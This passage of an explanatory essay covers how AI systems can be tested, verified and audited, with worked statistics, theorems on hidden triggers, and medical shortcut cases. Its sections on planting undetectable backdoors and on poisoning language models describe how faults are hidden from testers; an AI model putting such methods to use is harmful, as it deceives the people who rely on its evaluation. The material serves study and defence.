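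Even a representative sample supports only a claim about the average rate. An overall rate of one in 10,000 is compatible with a rate of one in 100 among a group that makes up 1% of patients. A hospital that wants to bound that group's rate at one in 10,000 needs 30,000 trials from that group alone. Random sampling is also a poor guide to what happens when someone searches for inputs that cause harm, or when a hidden fault has a trigger that tests almost never include.

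Someone also has to recognise each failure. If the doctors overlook a random 20% of harmful answers, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n, and the testers need 37,500 clean trials instead of 30,000. Systematic mistakes are worse because more trials do not correct for them. Suppose the testers replace the doctors with a second language model, and both models have wrongly learned that a heart attack always causes chest pain. The second model will approve every dangerous answer that follows from this error. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the judge and the test equipment now mattered more.

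Finally, the system in use has to be the one the testers examined. Suppose the chatbot gives a harmful answer on trial 20,000, its developer retrains it, and the next 10,000 answers are harmless. Taken alone, the trials of the new version support a bound of only about one in 3,300. The 19,999 earlier harmless answers should not be added to them, because they came from the old version. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. This concern is strong for neural networks, because retraining can change many weights at once and nobody can tell from the new weights which answers will differ.

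### What earlier evidence is worth

Discarding everything known about the old version seems wasteful, though. Reviewers can use that knowledge in a Bayesian calculation, in which they state how strongly they believe something before a test, then adjust that belief based on the result.

As a simplification, suppose there are only two possibilities: either the chatbot practically never gives a harmful answer, or it does so at least once in 10,000 messages. Call these "good" and "bad". A good chatbot will almost certainly pass n trials, while a bad one will do so with a probability of at most about e^(−n/10,000). Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the chatbot is bad by this factor:

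odds of bad after the test = odds of bad before the test × e^(−n/10,000)

To be 95% sure that the chatbot is good, reviewers need odds of 1 to 19 that it is bad. If they start undecided, at 1 to 1, they need about 29,400 clean trials, close to the number from the rule of three. If they are already 80% sure that it is good, they start at 1 to 4 and need about 15,600. If they are 90% sure, they need about 7,500.

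Reviewers can use the same method to calculate how much retesting an update requires. If they have reached 95% confidence and think there is a 10% chance that the update will turn a good chatbot into a bad one, their confidence falls to 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. They need about 11,700 new clean trials to return to 95%, which is fewer than starting again would take but still a lot for a developer that releases an update every month.

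Using an initial belief about the software to shorten testing is only as justified as the belief itself. Littlewood and Strigini imagined an observer who sees software run perfectly for 1,000 hours and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one version of their calculation, the observer must already have put that chance at about 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

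For conventional software, engineers can earn such a belief by studying the design. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how this works in aviation, where nobody relies on testing alone. If engineers have good grounds to be 95% confident that a system contains no faults, then n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely, instead of giving only an even chance of another n. Manufacturers can then start with a few aircraft and use each year's record to justify the next. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised this approach when it relies only on tests and accumulating experience. Bloomfield and Rushby accept it only when engineers have justified confidence at the start.

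They think the understanding behind that confidence is currently infeasible for AI because its workings are opaque. A bound from 30,000 clean trials is just as valid for an opaque chatbot as for a transparent one. The main statistical disadvantage of opacity is that reviewers have less reason to start at 80% or 90%, so they need more trials. Inspecting the chatbot's internals could reduce that number if it gave reviewers good reasons to start higher.

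### Certifying language models

Researchers have applied these methods to language models. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for specifying what a test should cover. A Lumos program, called a specification, defines a distribution of prompts, meaning a set of possible prompts and the probability of drawing each one.

One specification uses a medical database that links drugs and diseases. The program picks a drug at random, then a disease that the drug treats and another for which it is dangerous. It then writes a question asking which drug treats the first disease but is unsuitable for someone with the second. The model receives the question with background text and several possible answers, and a separate program checks its choice. Each trial starts afresh, which keeps the trials independent.

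Lumos then calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval, which extends the reasoning behind the rule of three to any number of failures. The method excludes a success rate if it would give less than a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least as low. The remaining rates form a 95% confidence interval.

Chaudhary and colleagues tried this on two small models that can interpret images, using 200 simulated road scenes for each test. In one test the road was always clear and the question was whether a right turn was possible. The interval for Qwen2-VL's success rate was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. The researchers describe the result in rain as a critical safety risk, but the model was being too cautious, since it rejected a turn that it could have made. A more worrying failure came from a model called Llava,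 which was shown a barrier across the road and answered that the road was clear and there was no need to stop.

Intervals like these are good for identifying poor models, but 200 samples are too few to show that a model is very good. Even if a model had passed all 200 trials, the interval would have extended down to a success rate of about 98%. At that rate, a car would misjudge one barrier in 50, which would make it unfit for the road.

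The interval also applies only to prompts the specification can generate. A model might answer the database questions well and still misunderstand a frightened patient who describes three symptoms in one sentence. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on how accurately a program judges the answers. They also require that this program stay the same throughout and carry nothing over from one trial to the next.

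The way a model picks its words can affect the result of a safety test. Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether models would reveal private email addresses. When they checked one reply to each prompt under the usual settings, the interval for the probability of keeping the address private was 94% to 99%. They then used a tool that bounds this probability across all the replies a model could give, and the average bounds for Qwen3 fell to between 52% and 76%. A certificate based on the usual settings would have missed much of this risk.

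A bound on the average failure rate also does not show whether a particular answer is true, although other researchers have developed guarantees for individual factual claims.

Despite these gaps, behavioural testing can provide a guarantee for the triage chatbot. If one harmful answer in 10,000 is acceptable, testers can show from outputs alone that the chatbot stays within that limit, but only for one version of the chatbot, one population of patients and one definition of harm. They cannot do the same for fatal crashes before a new car goes on sale, because the test would need 275 million miles of driving, which would have to come from the public using the car.

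## Proofs about rare hidden failures and what inspection adds

A clean test record can mislead badly when the inputs that cause harm are rare in testing but common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large the mistake can be. One example is a driverless car that was rarely tested in snow but is used where it snows on nearly every trip.

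### How far a hidden trigger can mislead testers

The first theorem compares two models. One is safe, and the other gives exactly the same outputs except on certain inputs, called triggers, where it does more harm. The theorem uses four quantities:

- ε, the probability that a random test input is a trigger
- δ, the probability that a random input in actual use is a trigger
- L, the loss gap, which is the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1
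- m, the number of tests

The testers see only outputs, and they have to estimate the average harm in use. Whatever method they choose, its expected error for at least one of the two models will be:

error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is the probability that m random tests include no trigger. When that happens, both models would give the same answers, so the testers can only guess which one they have. The average harm in use differs by at least δL between the models, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δL/2. A guess is wrong half the time, so the expected error in this case is at least δL/4.

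Suppose the triage chatbot gives dangerous advice whenever a message contains a certain phrase. The phrase appears in one test message in a million, but after launch a health campaign raises that to one in ten. With ε = 0.000001, δ = 0.1, L = 1 and 100,000 tests, the testers have about a 90% chance of never seeing the phrase. The expected error is then at least 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023, which is large when the true rate of harm is either zero or 10%. The testers would need about three million messages to have a 95% chance of seeing the phrase even once.

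The rule of three still holds for messages like those in the test. The problem comes from the distribution shift, because the theorem's minimum error would shrink to about two in ten million if the phrase were no more common in use than in testing. Srivastava also notes that the theorem concerns worst-case models and does not imply that ordinary training produces hidden triggers.

A second theorem covers testers who choose each question based on earlier answers rather than at random. It scatters the triggers using a hash function, which gives every input a number that looks random, so earlier answers offer no clue to where the triggers are. Each question then has a probability of ε of hitting a trigger, however the testers choose it. But this scattering also makes triggers rare in use, so the minimum error is only (εL/4)(1 − mε), again about two in ten million with the figures above. Many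 natural triggers are easier to find. For example, testers who think snow might be a trigger can test driving in snow.

A third theorem describes a trigger that is hard to find even though it is common in use. It relies on a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse without a secret. Each input has two parts and is a trigger if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Random inputs almost never meet this condition, but someone with the secret can make every input meet it. Testers with realistic computing power then have almost no better than an even chance of telling the safe model from the unsafe one.

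This result requires that somebody deliberately supplies the triggers and that the testers cannot calculate the function themselves. If they could, they would be able to make a trigger by picking any second part and working out the first. Since the model computes the function internally, anyone who read it out of the weights could make triggers this way. Inspection would therefore be an advantage here, although Srivastava's own theorem about inspection concerns a different method.

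### Whether inspection escapes the limit

In that theorem, the testers have a probe that detects whether an input is a trigger. Its quality, γ, is its sensitivity plus its specificity (the share of non-triggers it correctly clears) minus one. To estimate the harm in use to within r, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, it is enough to have this many inputs from actual use, and as many again from the tests:

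m ≥ (18 / γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

When sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, γ is 0.8, and an estimate within five percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 62,000 inputs of each kind. The trigger probability ε does not appear in the formula, and Srivastava concludes that probing "bypasses these barriers".

However, the comparison is uneven because the testers with a probe have inputs from actual use, while the behavioural testers in the earlier theorems do not. If the behavioural testers had the same inputs, they could run the model on them and average the scores of its outputs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, shows that about 740 inputs would give the same precision and confidence. The testers would not need to know whether a trigger existed or what it was. The probe does not remove the need for scoring either,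 because Srivastava's method also uses scored outputs. The theorem's advantage therefore comes from the samples of actual use rather than from inspection.

The proof also contains a mistake. It splits inputs into those the probe flags and those it clears, then corrects the average harm in each group for the probe's errors, but the correction doesn't account for the groups' sizes. Suppose the probe is 90% accurate on both kinds of input, triggers make up 10% of inputs, and only triggers cause harm. The correction gives an average harm of 0.56 on triggers, when the true figure is 1. Including the group sizes would fix the mistake.

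A harder problem is that the theorem assumes testers have a probe for the right variable. Researchers usually train probes on labelled examples, but testers who have never seen a trigger have no such examples.

If researchers did find the right variable, a probe could still help in ways the theorem does not describe. With sensitivity and specificity of 99%, a probe run on a million test messages containing one trigger would flag about 10,000 harmless messages and, very probably, the trigger. Doctors could find the fault by reading about 10,000 answers instead of a million. The probe could also keep running after launch. If triggers rose to one message in ten, the share of flagged messages would rise from 1% to nearly 11%, which would warn the hospital before anyone had judged an answer.

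### Planted faults that full access cannot reveal

Some faults would escape even a tester who could read every weight. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision by slightly altering the input. The company could then sell the bank's customers advice on which digits of the requested amount to change. The bank's accuracy tests would look normal, because ordinary applications almost never contain the right alteration.

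Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results. The first applies to any model, but only to testers who can query it without reading its weights. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that is easy to verify but infeasible to forge without a key. When part of an application contains a valid signature, the check sets the output instead of the model. Assuming that one-way functions exist, testers cannot find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone who read the weights might notice the check but still could not produce an input that activates it.

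The second result holds against testers who have the full weights and the training data. It covers a narrow class of networks with one hidden layer, in which the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and then trains only the output weights. A dishonest trainer draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution, which contains a pattern along a secret vector. Adding that vector to an input flips the sign of every hidden unit's output, which reverses the decision.

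A tester could tell this network from an honest one only by solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible. A similar construction uses the common kind of neuron that turns negative sums into zero, and relies on how hard it is to find a faint pattern in noisy data.

The theorem shows that, under these assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a fault in certain small networks and no efficient inspection will detect it. It does not show that such faults arise by accident, that every planted fault is undetectable, or that the method works on a modern language model. The result matters for the triage chatbot mainly if the hospital has reason to distrust whoever trained the chatbot.

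A user may also be able to neutralise a fault that cannot be detected. The user can add random noise to several copies of an input and average the model's answers, which masks a small alteration to the input. This fails if the trainer knows how much noise to expect and designs a larger alteration. The bank could instead supply the random numbers used in training and demand a cryptographic proof that the company used them as agreed. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the training alone, and this approach does not help a bank that depends on the company to decide how to train the model.

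Later work shows that whether a defender can reconstruct a planted rule depends on how it was planted. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels on some of its training examples. If training installs a trigger rule this way, the model has in effect learned the rule from those examples. A defender with full access and as many labelled examples can repeat the process and reconstruct the rule, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

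Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. In one experiment, the trigger depended on a single secret position in a list of 16 numbers. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides stayed at chance, about 50%.

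The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which is the same difficulty testers face in Srivastava's theorem. The result also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly. Kaneko cites Andis Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots.

### What a verifier can prove

Testers look for inputs that cause failures, while formal verification tries to prove that none exist. As Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) explain in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a verifier needs a network and precise descriptions of the allowed inputs and unsafe outputs, and then tries to establish whether any allowed input produces an unsafe output.

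Many verifiers work by calculating with ranges. For example, a neuron might have inputs of 0.9 and 0.2 and weights of 2 and −1. If each input can vary by 0.05 in either direction, the largest possible sum is 2 × 0.95 − 0.15 = 1.75 and the smallest is 2 × 0.85 − 0.25 = 1.45. This short calculation covers infinitely many inputs. The verifier repeats it layer by layer, and if the final range contains no unsafe output, it has proved that no input in the starting range can produce one.

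The ranges tend to grow wider than they should. Suppose a later neuron receives two copies of the value between 1.45 and 1.75 and subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but a simple verifier treats the copies as independent and reports a range from −0.3 to 0.3. Over many layers, such errors can make the final range too wide to prove anything. Verifiers can reduce the errors by dividing the problem into smaller cases, but this takes more computing.

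The property researchers study most is robustness to small changes. For the car, a verifier might prove that the network will still label a particular photograph a stop sign after any change of up to 1% in each pixel. Such a proof rules out a large class of attacks on that photograph, but it does not cover other photographs of stop signs. It also does not show that the original label was correct, because a network can give the same wrong label to every altered version of an image.

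Goldwasser and colleagues see their result on planted faults as a major obstacle to certifying robustness as well. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust networks, and a dishonest trainer can make copies that no fast test can tell from the originals, but in which every input has a small alteration that changes the answer. A fast verifier that could confirm the original networks' robustness would also distinguish them from the copies, which the theorem rules out.

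Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) records eight teams and 25 sets of test problems, and the seventh competition took place in Lisbon in 2026. Ladner and Althoff (2026) report in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to a full large language model. They therefore verified single layers, mostly of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

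Ladner and Althoff checked the stand-in networks that researchers use to interpret models. In the worst layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym changed most of the 20 most active features in one stand-in. Of all the features in the top 20 before or after the swap, only 27% were there both times. In one example, a sentence about growing a pathogen activated features for disease, but a paraphrase activated features for workplace culture.

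The verifier could prove an upper limit on how far a stand-in's output differed from the real layer's across a region of similar inputs. Retraining one stand-in with this limit in mind lowered it by about 90%, but the verifier could still guarantee that a feature would stay the same for only two or three of the top 20. The stand-in was not the only cause, since GPT-2's own next word changed for 21% of the one-word substitutions.

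More computing power would not by itself let a verifier prove that the triage chatbot's answers are true. The verifier would also need a formal description of every message a person having a heart attack might send, including misspelt and incomplete ones, and of every reply that would be false for that person. Whether a reply is false depends on the patient's arteries, but the verifier can examine only the network's numbers.

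Mathematics is an exception because the question and the standard of correctness can both be stated formally. Ladner and Althoff, for instance, used AI tools to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The check shows that the proofs are correct without anyone tracing the AI's reasoning, but a diagnosis does not come with such a proof.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

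Most verifiers make little use of what researchers have learned about how a particular network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such knowledge makes proofs easier. They trained 151 very small, single-layer transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models differed only in their random starting point and were right 99.92% of the time on average.

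A computer can prove the model's exact accuracy by running it on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of how the model works, but it becomes infeasible if the inputs are much longer.

Gross and colleagues then worked out how the models solve the task. A transformer gives each item in its input some amount of attention. In these models, raising a number by one multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4, so the largest number usually got most of it. The model then copied the number it attended to. The order of the numbers made almost no difference.

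One proof used part of this explanation. The network's structure guarantees that if a model is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more complicated lists related to them. Since order hardly matters, the proof could also assume the worst possible order instead of checking each one. Shorter proofs used more of the explanation, for example by grouping all the numbers too small to receive much attention. The table gives the approximate amount of computation each of three proofs requires and the average accuracy it guarantees.

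| Proof | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding the model thus made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowered it by 25 more. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and some of the short ones guaranteed an accuracy of practically zero.

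Among proofs of the same length, more accurate explanations also gave better guarantees. Several proofs assumed that attention depended only on the size of each number. Guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for those of the 151 models where this assumption was closer to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on standards for the field, therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations.

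The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small irregularities in the weights that fit no explanation. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way unless it can show otherwise, so the assumed error can grow to many times the real one. Gross and colleagues suspect that the cancellation often has no short, readable explanation.

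These guarantees are also weak evidence against hidden triggers. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, while a trigger present in one in a million inputs would cause only about 17. Random testing would give a better estimate of average accuracy, though without the proof's certainty. If a model made eight mistakes on 10,000 random inputs, testers could be 95% confident that its accuracy was between about 99.84% and 99.97%.

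Later researchers have tried to extend the method. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues studied networks trained on group theory problems in 2025 and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound without lengthening the proof. The method requires a new handwritten proof for each model, and the 2026 paper shows how a proof could in principle follow automatically from a crosscoder, a stand-in network that describes many layers of a model using one shared set of features.

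The error of a whole model is hard to bound because each layer can magnify the error it receives and add its own. If every layer doubled the incoming error and added 0.01, the total after ten layers would exceed 10. The researchers obtained meaningful bounds for single layers of a 33-million-weight model that writes simple children's stories, but not for the whole model.

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to prove something narrower, that a circuit gives nearly the same output as the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. In tests on image classifiers, circuits that researchers had found by sampling could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input. Such a proof supports an explanation of the network but doesn't show that the network's answer is right.

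### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a broader programme called guaranteed safe AI, which Gross and colleagues cite in support of using proofs. In this programme, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can be about the system's proposed actions, so it does not have to explain the network that proposed them.

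A simple version for the car would be a small program that overrides the neural networks. Suppose the car travels at 50 kilometres an hour, takes half a second to react and can slow down by 7 metres per second every second, so that it needs about 7 metres to react and 14 to brake. The program could prevent the car from travelling at that speed unless the next 21 metres were clear, and engineers could prove that the car would always stop in time for a stationary obstacle, whatever its networks output.

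The proof is only as reliable as the world model. On ice, the same car might slow by only 1.5 metres per second every second and need about 71 metres to stop. A world model could include ice, but someone would have to anticipate it and everything else that might matter on a road. For the triage chatbot, the world model would have to cover human physiology and what patients do with the advice.

Supporters can reply that a guarantee may be probabilistic, so the world model could include a small chance of ice. Engineers would then need data to justify that probability, and collecting it would raise the same questions about rare events and changing conditions as any other test. The override program also needs input on whether the road ahead is clear. In a car that relies on cameras, that input comes from an opaque neural network, so the proof still depends on evidence that the network correctly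 detects what is on the road.

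## Audits of medical models that were right for the wrong reasons

A network can score well on a test by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data for reasons unrelated to the task. Some of the best-documented cases involve medical models built before 2022.

### The pneumonia model that treated asthma as good news

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is safer for them and cheaper. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one set of records, neural networks reached an AUROC of 86%, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted facts about a patient. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random patient who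 died a higher risk than a random patient who survived, so 50% is chance.

The project also tried a method that produces readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Doctors who used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their death rate.

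The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, though nobody found it inside them. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining the networks without the information about asthma, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need repair. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The project chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

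Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's data sets with a more accurate kind of readable model. The data included 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. The model has a graph for each fact, which shows how many points a given value adds to or subtracts from the patient's risk. It also has ten charts for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer. Each added point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. A fever above 41.5 degrees adds at least one point, which would raise a 10% risk of death to at least 23%.

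On 4,352 patients held back from training, this model had an AUROC of 85.7%, slightly better than logistic regression (84.3%) and two less readable methods. In its asthma graph, asthma again seemed to lower the risk, and a doctor could delete or redraw that graph. Two other graphs showed the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The 1990s project had missed both, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive treatment was again the reason.

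A doctor can find the fault by reading the model but cannot get the right number from it. The records contain little information about asthmatic patients treated at home, so the doctor has to rely on other knowledge to redraw the graph.

### Whether the fault lay in the model or in its use

London, who argued for validated accuracy over explanation, instead held that the model was correct about which patients are likely to die under standard care, because asthmatic patients who receive intensive care really are at lower risk than some others. In London's view, the mistake was to use this prediction to decide who needs care. London added that the problem is not confined to asthma, because everyone's outcome depends partly on treatment. With fuller records of who received which treatment, even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

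An ordinary test would miss the problem. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% will look accurate on records held back for testing, because those patients received intensive care too. Testing it on more records, or on records from other hospitals that treat asthma the same way, would only confirm the 5% more precisely. The triage chatbot would have the same fault if its developer trained it on earlier patients' outcomes without recording how doctors had treated them.

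A trial of the kind London recommended could have revealed the danger of sending asthmatic patients home, but perhaps only after some of them had come to harm. The readable rule had the advantage of showing the danger before any trial began. Caruana (2017) went further in a talk, arguing that even a model with an AUROC of 95%, trained on a million patients, is unsafe until a human expert can understand and edit it. The asthma case does not quite establish this. The reason to distrust the neural networks was found in a different model trained on similar data, and a doctor who asked how treatment had affected the records might have raised the same concern without reading any model.

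### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Other shortcuts depend on the habits of particular hospitals and stop working when a model is used at other hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, looked for such shortcuts in neural networks that they trained to detect signs of pneumonia. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana, and tested each model on new X-rays from the hospitals where it was trained and from elsewhere.

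A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 93.1% on new images from the same two sources, but 81.5% on images from Indiana. It also did worse when tested on each training hospital separately, scoring 80.5% at Mount Sinai and 73.3% at the NIH. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Nearly all the images with pneumonia in the combined test therefore came from Mount Sinai, and most of those without it came from the NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 86.1%.

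To check whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were split between the hospitals. They trained one network on each group.

| Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC at the training hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
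|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 84.9% | 68.3% |
| 9% | 1% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 5% | 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 89.9% | 64.1% |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. When the rates were unequal, it did better at the training hospitals and worse in Indiana. A buyer who saw only the training hospitals' results would have picked the network that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The drop also did not occur in networks trained at a single hospital, which did about as well in Indiana as on that hospital's patients.

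This experiment identified the cause of the drop without anyone looking inside a network. Zech and colleagues did look inside a separate network, which they had trained to recognise where an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. They divided each image into a grid of 49 squares and used the network's activations to calculate how strongly each square indicated that the image came from the NIH. On average, about 36 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The metal markers that technicians use to label left and right had a particularly strong influence.

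These heat maps show that clues to the hospital were available all over the image, but not that the pneumonia networks used them. The experiment with altered rates is much better evidence that they did.

A model trained and used at a single hospital can still be right for the wrong reasons. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 Mount Sinai X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the visible differences between the two sets of X-rays only after looking through the images.

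### The COVID-19 classifiers

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports that developers trained many COVID-19 models on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. In such a dataset, any consistent difference between the sources, however trivial, predicts the diagnosis perfectly, so a model can learn that difference instead of signs of the disease.

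DeGrave and colleagues had to recreate such models themselves because other researchers had published instructions for building their models instead of the trained models, as DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Their audit, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, is therefore evidence about a common method of building models and not about any particular product. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of these models was probably rare or nonexistent.

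DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on two data sets. One combined 408 positive X-rays, collected largely from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The other took both kinds from hospitals in one region of Spain, which the researchers expected to leave fewer shortcuts. They tested each network on new images from its own data set and on images from the other. When the networks were tested on the other data set, AUROC fell from 99.2% to 76% for one training set and from 99.5% to 70% for the other. An AUROC of 50% is chance, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

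The drop in performance remained when the researchers counted only Spanish cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Less visible disease therefore doesn't seem to explain it, although some people with COVID-19 have normal-looking lungs and images chosen for scientific papers probably show unusually clear signs of disease. Simpler networks did no better.

### What inspection added to the test results

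Tests at new hospitals had shown that the networks relied on patterns that did not hold there, but had not shown what those patterns were. To identify them, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which colour each pixel of an image by how much it influences the network's output.

Their method, called Expected Gradients, compares a patient's X-ray with reference images, here COVID-negative X-rays from the training data. It gradually blends a reference image into the patient's X-ray. At each stage, it calculates every pixel's gradient, or how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A pixel's importance is its average gradient multiplied by the difference in its brightness between the two images. For example, if a pixel's brightness is 0.7 in the X-ray and 0.2 in the reference, and its average gradient is 4, its importance is (0.7 − 0.2) × 4 = 2. The method then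 averages each pixel's importance over many references.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the corners of the image and the diaphragm, none of which radiologists routinely use to look for COVID-19. As a second approach, the researchers trained image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but also changed the markers and the image borders.

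Next, DeGrave and colleagues edited images by hand. In one example, they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The estimate for the positive image fell only from over 99.9% to about 98.8%, so the marker was not the network's only evidence. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and these almost never had as large an effect.

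The swap is a behavioural test, since it changes an input and records the output. The maps helped the researchers choose what to change. Testers might have thought of the markers without the maps, because Zech and colleagues had already written about them, but they would have been less likely to think of the patient's shoulders, which the maps also highlighted. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners of the image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose.

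DeGrave and colleagues also argue that testing at new hospitals can miss shortcuts that work everywhere. If more men than women had COVID-19 at every hospital, a network that can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray would gain accuracy everywhere without detecting any disease. Zech and colleagues give a more dangerous example. X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube inserted to treat it, so a network might learn to look for the tube. It could do well in tests at many hospitals and then miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

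This is a good argument for inspection, although DeGrave and colleagues conclude more than they measured. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They found that half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals, but did not measure how much of the remaining half came from these universal shortcuts.

A simpler precaution is to examine the data before training a diagnostic model. In the 2023 study *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, researchers built networks that each test for one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a network can separate positive images from negative ones, the data contain that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available set of COVID-19 X-rays assembled by computer scientists, but not in three sets curated by medical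 professionals. This check doesn't require access to a diagnostic model's weights, but it can find only the shortcuts that someone has thought to test for.

### Maps that hardly depend on the model

Checking saliency maps by editing images is important because some maps give almost no information about the network they are supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

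Maps based on the plain gradient and those from a method called GradCAM changed. Maps from two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same however many layers were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects in a picture and has no connection to the classifier.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the networks had learned to recognise its shape.

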